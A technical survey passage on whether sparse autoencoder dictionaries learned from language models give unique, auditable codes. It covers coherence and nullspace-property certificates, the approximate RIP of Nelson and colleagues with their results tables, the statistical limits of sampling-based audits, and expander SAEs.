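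*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard SAEs encourage nearly orthogonal features, which sounds like the opposite. But the comparison is with a matching-pursuit SAE, which picks features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained. That design can keep closely aligned features as long as they are not active on the same input. Standard SAEs may well have features that are closer to orthogonal than those of a matching-pursuit SAE, but less close than those of an SAE trained with a penalty.

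Both studies describe overlaps across many pairs of features, but the certificate depends only on the pair that overlaps most. If two features in the running example became identical, the average squared overlap would rise by about 0.01%, while μ would jump to 1. Such a pair can go unpenalized for thousands of steps in the method of Miller and colleagues, because the penalty covers a random 1,024 features at each training step and any given pair comes up about once in 4,000 steps.

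The dictionary probably contains at least one bad pair. Nelson and colleagues found pairs of features that point in nearly opposite directions, with an overlap close to −1. Large dictionaries also tend to split a concept into finer variants that point in similar directions. Absorption can also create a large overlap. If the feature for the token "short" is an equal mix of its own direction and the "starts with S" direction, its overlap with the "starts with S" feature is about 0.71, and the certificate stops at k = 1.

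*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports checking incoherence on a trained SAE. The SAE has 2,048 features and was trained on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, using one activation per sentence of reasoning. The paper states a theorem that SAE training recovers the true features if, among other conditions, the true features have μ < 1 and k is below c/μ for some constant c. An appendix on the "empirical validation" of these assumptions reports that the largest cosine similarity is "clearly bounded by a valid value" and that k is well within the theoretical bound.

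This validates less than it appears to. The condition μ < 1 rules out only exact duplicates and exact opposites, and the text gives no number for μ or c. The proof requires (2k − 1)μ < 1, the same inequality as the coherence certificate, so even μ = 0.1 would allow at most five active features. The proof also sets every active weight to the smallest allowed value, although the theorem allows unequal weights. When weights differ, interference from a strong feature can exceed the signal from a weak one.

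Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues measured the learned features, while the theorem is about the true ones. They argue that low reconstruction error makes the learned dictionary a reliable proxy. But suppose the true features are two directions in a plane, 30 degrees apart. Two perpendicular learned features can rebuild every combination of them exactly, with positive weights. The reconstruction error is then zero, even though the learned dictionary has coherence 0 and the true one has 0.87.

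Makhzani and Frey (2013) had already linked coherence to what an encoder can recover. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* showed that when a dictionary is incoherent enough, a single encoding step finds the right support. This is useful to an auditor because uniqueness guarantees only that there is one sparse code, not that the encoder will find it.

### Testing cancellations with a linear program

Coherence is computed from pairs of features, but two codes for the same activation differ by a cancellation, a list x of weights for which Dx = 0. Iouditski and Nemirovski (2018, first circulated in 2008) work with cancellations directly in *On Verifiable Sufficient Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery via ℓ1 Minimization*. They want to show that, ignoring signs, the k largest weights in every cancellation add up to less than half of the total.

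If that is true, codes with k active features are unique. If two such codes represented the same vector, their difference would be a cancellation in which every nonzero weight belonged to a feature active in at least one of the codes. The active features of one code, at most k of them, would then hold at least half of the total absolute weight, which the condition rules out. The condition also guarantees the stronger result that the sparse code is the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which a computer can find efficiently.

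The toy dictionary has only one cancellation, up to scaling, with weights 1, 1 and −√2. In absolute value, the largest weight makes up 41% of the total and the two largest make up 71%, so the condition holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2.

Finding the worst cancellation in a large dictionary is intractable, but we can bound it. Choose any matrix Y of the same size as D and let Q = I − YᵀD. If Dx = 0, then Qx = x. Suppose the absolute weights in x sum to 1. Then Qx is a weighted average of the columns of Q, apart from signs, so its k largest entries cannot sum to more than those of the worst column. If the k largest entries of every column sum to less than 1/2, the dictionary passes. Finding the best Y is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

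A developer who finds a suitable Y can publish it as a short proof that the dictionary's codes are unique. Y contains 3.1 million numbers, as many as the dictionary, and an auditor can check it with two matrix operations and a sort. Some dictionaries with unique codes may have no such short proof. Setting Y = D/(1 + μ) gives the coherence certificate, so the linear test is always at least as good as the coherence test.

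Finding Y takes more computation than checking it. For 4,096 features, the formula of Iouditski and Nemirovski gives a linear program with about 34 million constraints and 20 million variables. They already used a specialised algorithm instead of a standard solver at 256 features. A simpler version bounds only the share of the single largest weight and multiplies that bound by k. This version splits into 4,096 separate linear programs with 768 unknowns each, which one workstation can probably handle.

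### The semidefinite version and the measured results

d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui (2018), in *Testing the Nullspace Property using Semidefinite Programming*, also first circulated in 2008, bound the same share in another way. They describe the cancellation x and the choice of its k largest weights by a vector y, and then replace both vectors with tables of the products of their entries. The intractable part of the problem is the requirement that all the tables come from one pair of vectors. Dropping it leaves a semidefinite program, which is solvable. Its answer can only be too high, so an answer below 1/2 is again a certificate.

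The semidefinite test gave a lower bound than the other test on 563 of 600 small matrices with 40 columns, but never by more than about 0.04. For random matrices with 20 rows, both tests gave a median bound of 0.49 at k = 2 and about 0.66 at k = 3, so they typically certified two active features. With 32 rows, they certified four.

The small gain in accuracy takes a lot of computation. Proving the condition for k = 1 alone took one minute with 50 columns and more than 37 hours with 500. The worst-case running time grows roughly as N⁴, so 4,096 columns would take about 20 years on the same computer. Hardware has improved a great deal since then, but these times are only for k = 1, which is far below 40.

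These experiments used random matrices and standard ones from signal processing, such as a matrix that blurs an image. None used a dictionary learned from a neural network. Miller et al. and Zhang et al. did examine SAEs, and measured overlaps between pairs.

### Both tests stop at 27

Iouditski and Nemirovski prove that, for dictionaries with at least 32 times as many features as dimensions, their test cannot certify k at or above 2√(2M). For M = 768, that bound is about 78, but it applies only to dictionaries with at least 24,576 features, and this one has 4,096. For the semidefinite test, d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui give a counterexample that applies once there are at least twice as many features as dimensions. It sets the limit at √(2M), or 39.2, just below the k = 40 used here.

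A more careful calculation with the same kind of counterexample lowers the limit to √M, which is 27.7, and also covers the linear test.

1. Keep any 1,536 of the features. A Y that certifies the whole dictionary also certifies this part of it.
2. Let P be the matrix that moves any list of 1,536 weights to the nearest cancellation. The cancellations form a space of at least 768 dimensions, so the diagonal of P sums to at least 768.
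3. Because Q leaves cancellations unchanged, QP = P. The diagonal of QP therefore has the same sum.
4. That sum is also what one gets by multiplying each column of Q with the matching column of P and adding everything up. The columns of P are short and spread out, so the sum can be this large only if the k largest entries in some column of Q add up to at least k/(2√768).

That last number reaches 1/2 at k = 27.7. From that point on, the matrix P also gives a solution of the semidefinite program with a value of at least 1/2, so neither test can pass a dictionary of this size at k = 28 or above. The limit depends on the model and the SAE. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and therefore a limit of 48, so the SAE of Miller and colleagues, with 20 active features, could pass in principle.

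In practice, one pair of near-duplicates would probably prevent that. Two features one degree apart differ by a vector of length 0.017, which the remaining features can normally rebuild with small weights. In the resulting cancellation, the two near-duplicates hold more than half of the total weight, so the condition is actually false at k = 2 and the test is correct not to certify it. Even so, it may be that no activation has two sparse codes, because the competing code could have hundreds of small weights.

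A narrow pass also gives only a weak guarantee. If an activation has weights beyond the k largest, the smallest-sum code can differ from the true one by up to 2/(1 − 2α) times the total of those extra weights, where α is the certified share. This factor is 4 at α = 0.25 and 100 at α = 0.49.

### Positive weights and exact search

Most SAEs produce only positive weights, so the tests above rule out competing codes that the SAE could never output. Juditsky, Kılınç Karzan and Nemirovski (2018), in *Verifiable conditions of ℓ1-recovery for sparse signals with sign restrictions*, adapt the linear test to this case (the earlier paper spells Juditsky as Iouditski). The potential gain is large. They cite examples by David Donoho and Jared Tanner of matrices that allow exact recovery of positive codes with up to M/2 active features, which would be 384 in the running example. Checking the exact condition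 still seems intractable, so Juditsky and colleagues again use a linear program that may reject good matrices. They report that using the signs can increase the certified k and that the linear tests clearly outperform coherence.

Positive weights do not fully solve the problem of opposite features. With an exactly opposite pair, codes with one active feature pass the condition, but codes with two fail because the features cancel when both have weight 1, producing the same activation as the empty code. An encoder would rarely activate both, so this failure is probably harmless, but the test does not take the encoder's behavior into account.

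A slower option is to search for the spark exactly with a mixed-integer program. The program gives each feature a yes-or-no variable for whether it takes part in a cancellation, and minimises the number of yeses. The solver first allows fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the spark. It then fixes some variables to yes or no and repeats, discarding groups of combinations whose bound is already high enough.

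The first step of this search is nearly the same as the fast linear test. If no feature carries more than a share α₁ of the total weight in any cancellation, every cancellation must involve at least 1/α₁ features. By the argument above, α₁ is at least 1/(2√768), so the first lower bound on the spark is at most 56, short of the 81 an auditor needs. The solver has to close the gap by branching, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. For a dictionary of generic real numbers, the search would only confirm that the spark is 769. A search for near-cancellations would be more useful, but it has to compute eigenvalues as well as choose features, and the hardness results apply to it too.

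### Guarantees for typical codes

The certificates so far cover every set of active features, including sets that would never occur. A guarantee that covers only most sets can allow many more active features. Suppose 40 features are active with equal weights, and all overlaps have the Welch minimum size of 0.0325. In the worst case, the other 39 features disturb the reading of a feature by 39 × 0.0325, or 1.27 times its weight. If the overlaps have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical disturbance is √39 × 0.0325, or about 0.2 times its weight.

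d'Aspremont and El Karoui (2018), in *Weak Recovery Conditions from Graph Partitioning Bounds and Order Statistics*, describe a result of this kind by Emmanuel Candès and Yaniv Plan, in which ordinary coherence conditions ensure recovery with high probability if the signal follows a uniform distribution. For an SAE, that would mean that every set of 40 features is equally likely. A given pair of features would then be active together on about one token in 11,000, so a few near-duplicates would rarely matter.

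Real features do not occur together at random. "French" and "legal text" may both be active throughout a French contract. Features with similar directions often have related meanings, so they may be active together far more often than chance predicts. The uniform assumption is therefore least reliable for these pairs, which are also the most likely to be confused. Estimating how often they co-occur requires data from the model as well as the matrix.

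d'Aspremont and El Karoui put the randomness somewhere else. They draw a cancellation at random from a bell-curve distribution and ask whether its k largest weights almost always hold less than half of the total. This reduces to two problems about dividing up networks, both of which have good approximate solutions. The resulting test can certify values of k within a logarithmic factor of the true threshold, whereas the linear and semidefinite tests reach only about its square root. The price is the assumption that errors in recovering a code look like random cancellations, and the paper acknowledges that real errors have structure that this model might miss entirely. It sums up the approach as "conditions we can test, but cannot fully trust".

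### Concepts that overlap for good reason

All these certificates favour dictionaries whose features point in very different directions, but a model may store related concepts in similar directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that activations for days of the week, years, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B lie on curved surfaces, with similar meanings close together. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this geometry.

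As a simplified example of what this does to a certificate, suppose the days of the week lie on a circle in a plane and the dictionary has one feature for each. Neighbouring features are 51 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.62. Any three of them are linearly dependent, so the spark of the whole dictionary is at most 3, and uniqueness fails for k = 2. With a feature for each day of the year, neighbours would be about one degree apart, with an overlap of 0.9998. Both dictionaries describe the circle accurately, and neither causes confusion if a token activates only the feature for its own day.

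Bhalla and colleagues do find a role for incoherence. They prove that an ideal sparse decoder can represent a curved concept with a small, fixed group of features if, among other conditions, μ is below 1/(2k − 1). Here k is the number of dimensions one concept occupies, not the number of features active on a token, so a three-dimensional concept needs only μ < 0.2. Trained SAEs of five designs did not reach this ideal. They spread a concept over a larger, partly redundant group of features, many of which responded only to a limited range of values, such as particular decades.

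The angles between features were also a poor guide to which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and tried to recover the groups from pairwise similarity. Cosine similarity failed, but measures based on which features are active together separated the groups clearly. Features that jointly describe one concept can be almost perpendicular, so low coherence would not show that features represent independent concepts either.

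It may be possible to change the model to meet the certificate's requirements. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma around their penalised SAEs, accuracy on school mathematics problems did not fall as the penalty increased. But fine-tuning produces a different model. If the original model is already in use, forcing related features apart in its dictionary could improve the coherence score while making the dictionary a worse description of what the model computes.

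## Checking only the feature combinations that occur

A certificate such as the coherence test has to allow for every possible set of 80 features, although a trained SAE uses only a tiny fraction of them. Nelson and colleagues, who trained the SAE in the running example, propose a weaker condition that covers only the combinations that occur in real data. The condition concerns the uniqueness of codes, and they prove that, with further assumptions, it also makes the dictionary reproducible. To check the condition, an auditor needs the encoder and a supply of activations as well as the dictionary. Anyone can produce these for an open model such as Pythia-160M, but for a closed model the developer has to provide them.

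### One dictionary, two encoders

Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow two equally good encoders, so a stable dictionary is not enough. The simplest case has four features in a plane, pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). The first two can rebuild every point in the plane, and so can the last two. For the activation (1, 1), the first pair needs weights of 1 and 1, and the second pair about 0.91 and 0.91. One encoder could use only the first pair and another only the second, and they would reconstruct every point equally well without ever activating the same feature.

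In the general version, all the features lie in a k-dimensional space, and two different supports both span it, so any continuous encoder has an equally good alternative. This dictionary is artificial, since 4,096 features confined to 40 dimensions could not reconstruct 768-dimensional activations.

### The approximate RIP

The proposed condition is the approximate restricted isometry property, or aRIP. Let S be the set of features active in at least one of the codes of two independently drawn activations. In the running example, S has at most 80 features. The dictionary has the aRIP at level δ if, for every S that occurs with positive probability, the RIP inequality holds with that δ for every code that uses only features in S. The aRIP differs from the ordinary RIP only in covering fewer sets.

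Suppose the dictionary consists of the three toy features "French", "legal text" and "this is a test", and each token activates only one of them. Any two tokens then activate at most two features between them. The largest overlap between two features is 0.71, so the aRIP holds with δ = 0.71. If the text changes so that a token in a French contract activates both "French" and "legal text", while another token activates "this is a test", S contains all three features. These are linearly dependent, so the aRIP fails for the same dictionary.

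In signal processing, *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) had already used a shorter list, requiring the RIP only for supports that a model of the signal permits. In many images, for example, the large coefficients form a connected tree, and far fewer supports have this shape. The signal model determines the permitted supports in advance, whereas the aRIP takes its list from the encoder's output. If an activation has two good codes and the encoder always produces the same one, the other code's support may never occur, in which case the aRIP does not cover it.

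### From matching patches to matching features

The main theorem compares two SAEs trained separately on the same data. If both have the aRIP and satisfy several other assumptions, their dictionaries and codes approximately match, apart from the order and signs of the features.

1. Each support of 40 features spans a flat, 40-dimensional patch of activation space. The aRIP ensures that two patches of the same SAE stay well apart, except where they share features.
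2. Choose 40 sufficiently varied activations that share a support in the first SAE and also share a support in the second. Both SAEs reconstruct these activations closely, so the two patches must nearly coincide.
3. For each feature, find two supports in the first SAE that have only that feature in common. The matching patches in the second SAE also have exactly one feature in common, which becomes its partner.
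4. Show that the partner does not depend on which supports were chosen and that no two features have the same partner. The distances between matched features and between matched codes then shrink to zero along with the reconstruction error.

Step 3 requires two such supports for every feature, so it fails if two features are always active together. The theorem also shows only that the SAEs agree with each other, and two SAEs could agree and both be wrong about what the model represents. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call agreement between runs statistical identifiability and agreement with an unobserved truth structural identifiability.

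The reconstruction error ε also has to satisfy

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²),

for every activation. Here ζ measures how varied the 40 activations in step 2 are. With activations of length 1 and k = 40, the limit is about 0.007 even in the best case, in which δ is 0 and the codes are as varied as possible. The SAEs trained on Pythia have a typical error of about 0.4, which is some 60 times too large. Even the best SAE trained on synthetic data, with an error of about 0.03, does not qualify. The theorem gives a reason to expect that the aRIP helps, but it does not guarantee anything about the SAEs in the experiments.

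Nelson and colleagues have since formalised the argument in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and found a gap in step 2. The earlier proof did not show that 40 varied activations with a common support in the first SAE would also have a common support in the second. Suppose the codes on two features fall only on two lines in a plane. Together they vary in both directions, but the second SAE could use a different support for each line, and neither support would have to match the whole plane. The corrected assumption is that the codes on each support fill a region with positive volume. The second SAE has only finitely many supports, so at least one of them must cover a part of that region with positive volume, and the varied activations can be chosen from that part.

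Lean has verified the bounds on dictionaries and codes, but not the volume argument, which remains a written proof. The formal version replaces probabilities with non-probabilistic conditions. It also showed that two of the original assumptions were unnecessary, including the one that each code has the best possible weights for its support. Whether a trained SAE satisfies the remaining assumptions is an empirical question.

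### An average over eigenvalues

As with the coherence certificate, the smallest valid δ for a set S is the largest distance between 1 and any eigenvalue of its table of overlaps G, also called the Gram matrix. Instead of this maximum, Nelson and colleagues compute the average squared distance:

(1/|S|) Σ (λᵢ − 1)² = tr(G²)/|S| − 1.

The two sides are equal because every feature has length 1, so the eigenvalues sum to |S|. Since tr(G²) is the sum of the squared entries of G, the score also equals |S| − 1 times the average squared overlap between two different features in S. For a set of a given size, the score therefore measures only the average squared overlap between pairs, even though the aRIP is a condition on whole sets.

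The expected score for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions is 79/768, or 0.103. The standard SAE on Pythia scores 0.183, and a version trained to reduce the score reaches 0.114, so the second version's features overlap about as much as random directions do. But a typical set of 80 random directions has a largest eigenvalue of about 1.75, which makes δ about 0.75, so an auditor who required δ = 0.5 would reject it.

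The score can also be low when uniqueness fails completely. If one eigenvalue is 0, the features are linearly dependent. The other 79 eigenvalues must then sum to 80, and if they are all equal, the score is only 1/79, or 0.013. A set with a score of 0.114 could have as many as eight eigenvalues of zero. Replacing one of 80 perpendicular features with a copy of another gives a score of 0.025, less than a quarter of the value for random directions, although no code can distinguish the two copies. The published figures are also averages over many sets, which could hide a few very bad ones.

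Computing the smallest and largest eigenvalues for each set of features would avoid this problem. This takes a millisecond or two for a set of 80 features on an ordinary processor, so an auditor could test a million sets in about half an hour. The eigenvalues would give the actual δ for each set, and the eigenvectors would show which features cause a failure. Nelson and colleagues do not report either eigenvalue for any set, so their conclusion that trained dictionaries satisfy an approximate RIP depends on average scores, which are far too high to establish it.

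The sets they measure also differ from those in the definition. Checking all pairs of activations would take too much computation, so they take one activation and select the 80 features with the largest encoder scores in absolute value. They argue that this tends to pick features with similar directions, which are the most likely to cause problems. But the 40 lower-scoring features may never be active together on any real token, and two real supports could together contain a near-dependence that this shortcut misses. An auditor could instead sample actual pairs of activations with almost no extra computation.

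### Results for four kinds of SAE

Nelson and colleagues compared four designs, each of which adds one change to the design before it.

- TopK is the standard SAE, which has positive weights.
- AbsTopK keeps the 40 scores with the largest absolute values, so weights can be negative and the dictionary does not need a separate feature for each opposite direction.
- iSAE, short for identifiable SAE, adds a penalty on the aRIP score during training.
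- iSAE-ME replaces the single-pass encoder with one that refines the code in five steps.

They trained several copies of each design with different random seeds and matched each feature to its counterpart in another copy. Dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine similarity between matched features. Code overlap is the number of features active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one. They computed code overlap once with the SAEs' own encoders and once with a separate solver applied to the same dictionaries.

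Besides Pythia-160M, they used the image model DINOv2 and two synthetic datasets. Each synthetic dataset combines 4,096 planted features without noise. In one, the features point in random directions, and in the other they form clusters of similar directions.

| Data | SAE | aRIP score | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap (encoder) | Code overlap (solver) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
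| | AbsTopK | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| | iSAE | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.163 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.159 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| | iSAE | 0.130 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.137 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |
| Synthetic, random | TopK | 0.098 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
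| | iSAE | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Synthetic, clustered | TopK | 0.120 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.229 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
| | iSAE | 0.095 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.230 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 |

On Pythia, two standard SAEs share about 23 of the 40 active features on a typical token. Allowing negative weights raises this to about 31, the best result for this model. Adding the aRIP penalty then lowers it to about 28, even though the score improves, and the five-step encoder lowers it to about 22. On DINOv2, the penalty makes the encoders' codes more stable, but the five-step encoder again makes them less stable than the standard SAE's. The five-step encoder has the lowest reconstruction error on both models, so better reconstruction did not bring better agreement. Nelson and colleagues suspect that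 its codes agree less because it is hard to train.

The aRIP score is a poor predictor of which designs are more stable. TopK and AbsTopK have the same score on Pythia but very different code overlaps. On the random synthetic data, the standard SAE has the best score and by far the worst overlap. On the clustered data, iSAE-ME has the worst score and the best overlap, probably because a dictionary that recovers clustered features must contain features with similar directions.

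The experiments are fairly quick to repeat. Training on 512 million Pythia activations took about four hours for the standard SAE and five for iSAE-ME, including the time to run the language model. The penalty itself added almost no time.

### Telling a bad dictionary from a weak encoder

Two SAEs can produce different codes because their dictionaries differ or because their encoders fail to find good codes. The amortisation gap is the loss from using a fast encoder instead of solving for each code separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive and well trained enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

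To separate the two causes, Nelson and colleagues kept each dictionary and replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a solver that needs no training. The solver finds the feature that best matches the part of the activation not yet explained, adds it to the code and recalculates all the weights. It repeats these steps until 40 features are active.

On the random synthetic data, code overlap with the AbsTopK dictionaries is 0.914 for the solver and 0.487 for the encoders, so the dictionaries are good and the encoders are the weak part. The five-step encoder fixes this and reaches 0.997. With the standard dictionaries, even the solver reaches only 0.172, so a better encoder would not have been enough.

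In all eight comparisons on real activations, the solver's codes agree with each other less than the encoders' codes do. Nelson and colleagues point out that a solver should do at least as well as an encoder if the dictionary is well conditioned, so a stable dictionary need not be well conditioned. But the solver, which they call an oracle, is a greedy method that can select a wrong feature early and never remove it. Encoders trained in the same way may also learn the same preference among several equally good codes. Their agreement would then partly reflect the training procedure and would not show that the code is unique.

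The solver also provides the best evidence for the aRIP penalty. On Pythia, the penalty raises the solver's overlap from 0.398 to 0.472, while dictionary similarity falls slightly. This suggests the penalty makes codes easier to determine from the dictionary, although the encoder does not benefit.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports a similar swap on synthetic data and attributes more of the problem to the dictionary. It used a different solver, FISTA, which repeatedly adjusts the code to reduce the error and shrinks small weights to zero. Replacing the encoder barely improved recovery of the planted features when the dictionary was learned by an SAE, but the same solver recovered them almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, even with 10,000 features. Many of the learned directions were wrong, which no solver can correct. Nobody knows the true dictionary for real activations, so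 an auditor can check whether codes agree but can't confirm that they are right.

### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose an auditor computes the extreme eigenvalues for each of n = 1,000,000 independently drawn tokens and finds no violation. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, or three in a million. This is the rule of three, the standard calculation behind the spot checks described earlier. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the same rule because a side effect that nobody saw in a trial may still exist.

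Here the 95% upper limit is three violations per million tokens. For a model that processes a billion tokens a day, that still allows up to 3,000 violations a day. Lowering the limit to three a day would take a billion draws without a violation. One processor core could do that in a few weeks, and a thousand could do it in about half an hour, so computing power is not the main obstacle. However, the draws must be independent, and neighbouring tokens in the same document are not.

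A sample of pairs supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose that, for each of the 512 million training activations, exactly one other activation in the data has a support that violates the aRIP when combined with its own. Every activation would then be affected, but only about one random pair in 512 million would show a violation, so a test of a million pairs would have about a 0.2% chance of finding any. Calderbank, Howard and Jafarpour (2009), in *Construction of a Large Class of Deterministic Sensing Matrices*, identified this difficulty for a statistical version of the RIP, which has to hold only for most randomly drawn codes. They showed that this version does not imply unique codes, even with high probability, so they added uniqueness as a separate requirement.

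These tests also cover only the data source they sample from. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the aRIP does not avoid the NP-hardness of checking the full RIP, and that they cannot claim their results carry over to other data. An SAE can fail on a new combination of familiar features. In a small example in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, the training data contained features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3, and the SAE failed to reconstruct activations that combined 1 and 3. An attacker can also search for an input that activates a nearly dependent set, and the rate of such inputs in web text does not limit how often that search succeeds.

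*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows how quickly sampling can become impractical for another kind of explanation, one that describes a classifier's behaviour in a region around one input. The auditor sees a random sample of inputs, along with the classifier's decisions and the explanations, and estimates how many explanations are inaccurate. Testing an explanation requires other inputs from its region, so if the smallest region contains a share λ of the data, the required sample is roughly proportional to 1/λ. The paper proves that some auditing method succeeds with about that many inputs and that no method can do much better in general.

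λ can be extremely small in high dimensions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three concentric spheres, where a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With d = 100 dimensions, that is less than one part in 10⁴⁷.

This bound does not apply directly to the aRIP, because an auditor who holds the dictionary can compute the eigenvalues of any set exactly. But the theorem of Nelson and colleagues also assumes that the codes on every observed support are varied, and checking this is difficult for the same reason. An auditor would need many activations with exactly the same 40 active features. There are more than 10⁹⁶ possible supports, so many of those that occur even in 512 million tokens probably occur only once. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need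 more access to the model. For an SAE, that access would let an auditor write inputs aimed at a particular support instead of waiting for it to occur again.

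## Dictionaries built so that the guarantee is known in advance

The checks so far all start from a finished dictionary. A developer could instead restrict the dictionary before training, so that a theorem guarantees unique codes without a search through sets of features. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) does this by fixing in advance which dictionary entries must be zero. Other researchers train a dictionary with small overlaps between features and then adapt the language model to it.

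### A random pattern of zeros

In an expander SAE, each feature has nonzero entries in only d of the M dimensions, whereas in an ordinary SAE it can have them in all M. A random draw picks the d dimensions for each feature before training, and training adjusts only the values in those dimensions. One of the trained dictionaries has M = 512, N = 4,096 and d = 7, which leaves 28,672 values to learn instead of about 2.1 million.

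Features that share too many dimensions can cancel. For example, any eight features that use the same seven dimensions are linearly dependent, so a pattern that allows this has a spark of at most 8. An expander is a pattern that limits this sharing. If each feature is linked to each of its d dimensions, a set of s features has ds links. The pattern is an expander if every set of up to 2k features reaches at least (1 − γ)ds different dimensions. Counting the links one at a time, at most a fraction γ of them lead to a dimension that an earlier link already reached.

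The guarantee also depends on the trained values. Let β be √d times the largest absolute entry in the dictionary. It equals 1 if all the nonzero entries are equally large, and it approaches √d if some feature concentrates on a single dimension. Mendoza-Smith proves that if 2β²γ < 1, every code u with at most 2k active features satisfies

‖Du‖₁ ≥ √d (1/β − 2βγ) ‖u‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The proof limits how much the features can cancel.

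1. Each feature has length 1 and no entry above β/√d, so its absolute entries sum to at least √d/β. Without any cancellation, ‖Du‖₁ would be at least (√d/β)‖u‖₁.
2. Sort the active features from the largest weight to the smallest and add them one at a time. A link collides if an earlier feature already reaches its dimension. Because every set expands, the first r features have at most γdr collisions, for every r.
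3. Collisions therefore cannot concentrate on the features with the largest weights. Each one contributes at most β/√d times its feature's weight, and together they contribute at most βγ√d‖u‖₁.
4. A colliding link can reduce the total by at most twice its own size, because it adds nothing and cancels an equal amount. Subtracting twice the amount in step 3 from the amount in step 1 gives the bound.

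If the bound is positive, no combination of 2k or fewer features cancels, so the spark is above 2k and codes with k active features are unique. The bound also limits how far apart two codes can be when their reconstructions are close. Under a stricter condition, β²γ(2k + 1) < 1, orthogonal matching pursuit (the greedy solver from the previous section) finds the correct support of every exactly k-sparse code.

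As with ordinary dictionaries, a high spark alone is of little use. Almost any choice of real values gives one, unless some small set of features reaches fewer dimensions than it has members. Expansion also protects against near-cancellation. In theory it can do this for a k that grows in proportion to M, whereas the coherence test's guarantee only holds for k up to about √M.

### What the zeros cost

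Mendoza-Smith trained expander SAEs with 64 active features per token on four open models. In the table, "loss recovered" is 1 if the model predicts text as well from the reconstruction as from the original activation, and 0 if it does no better than with the activation set to zero.

| Model and layer | Dictionary | Learned decoder values | Relative error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | d = 7 | 73 times fewer | 0.541 | 0.817 |
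| | d = 200 | 2.6 times fewer | 0.415 | 0.902 |
| | ordinary | | 0.342 | 0.947 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | d = 10 | 77 times fewer | 0.520 | 0.767 |
| | d = 300 | 2.6 times fewer | 0.399 | 0.889 |
| | ordinary | | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 12 | d = 7 | 293 times fewer | 0.764 | 0.828 |
| | d = 102 | 20 times fewer | 0.681 | 0.919 |
| | ordinary | | 0.489 | 0.983 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 12 | d = 7 | 293 times fewer | 0.757 | 0.608 |
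| | d = 102 | 20 times fewer | 0.720 | 0.758 |
| | ordinary | | 0.499 | 0.958 |

Extreme sparsity also makes features harder to interpret. Two language models rated 25 features from each of three Pythia-70M dictionaries on a five-point scale, without being told which dictionary a feature came from. The average rating was 3.59 for the ordinary SAE, 3.72 for d = 200 and 2.83 for d = 7.

A developer can save as many values by training an ordinary dictionary with fewer features as by using an expander SAE. On Pythia-70M, expander SAEs recovered 0.10 to 0.21 more of the loss than these smaller dictionaries. On the larger models, the smaller dictionaries often did better. The one matched to the d = 102 expander SAE has 816 features and recovered 0.945 of the loss on Qwen and 0.873 on Llama. Replacing the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit narrowed these gaps but did not close them.

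A dictionary of 816 features in 2,048 dimensions can have all its features linearly independent. An auditor can check for independence and measure the margin by computing the smallest eigenvalue of the 816 × 816 matrix of overlaps between features. If it is comfortably above zero, codes are unique however many features are active, and no expansion theorem is needed. But a dictionary of 816 features is more likely than one of 16,384 to lack the rare feature an auditor is looking for.

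### Whether the theorem covers the trained dictionaries

Checking that a given pattern is an expander is NP-hard. Theorists know only that a random pattern of suitable size is an expander with high probability. Mendoza-Smith measured β on the Pythia-70M dictionaries and searched for sets that expand badly, using 1,000 random sets, 30 greedy searches and the closest neighbours of every feature. This search gives only a lower limit on γ, but both conditions failed in every trained setting even at that limit. Mendoza-Smith therefore presents the theorems as motivation for the design, not as certificates for the experiments.

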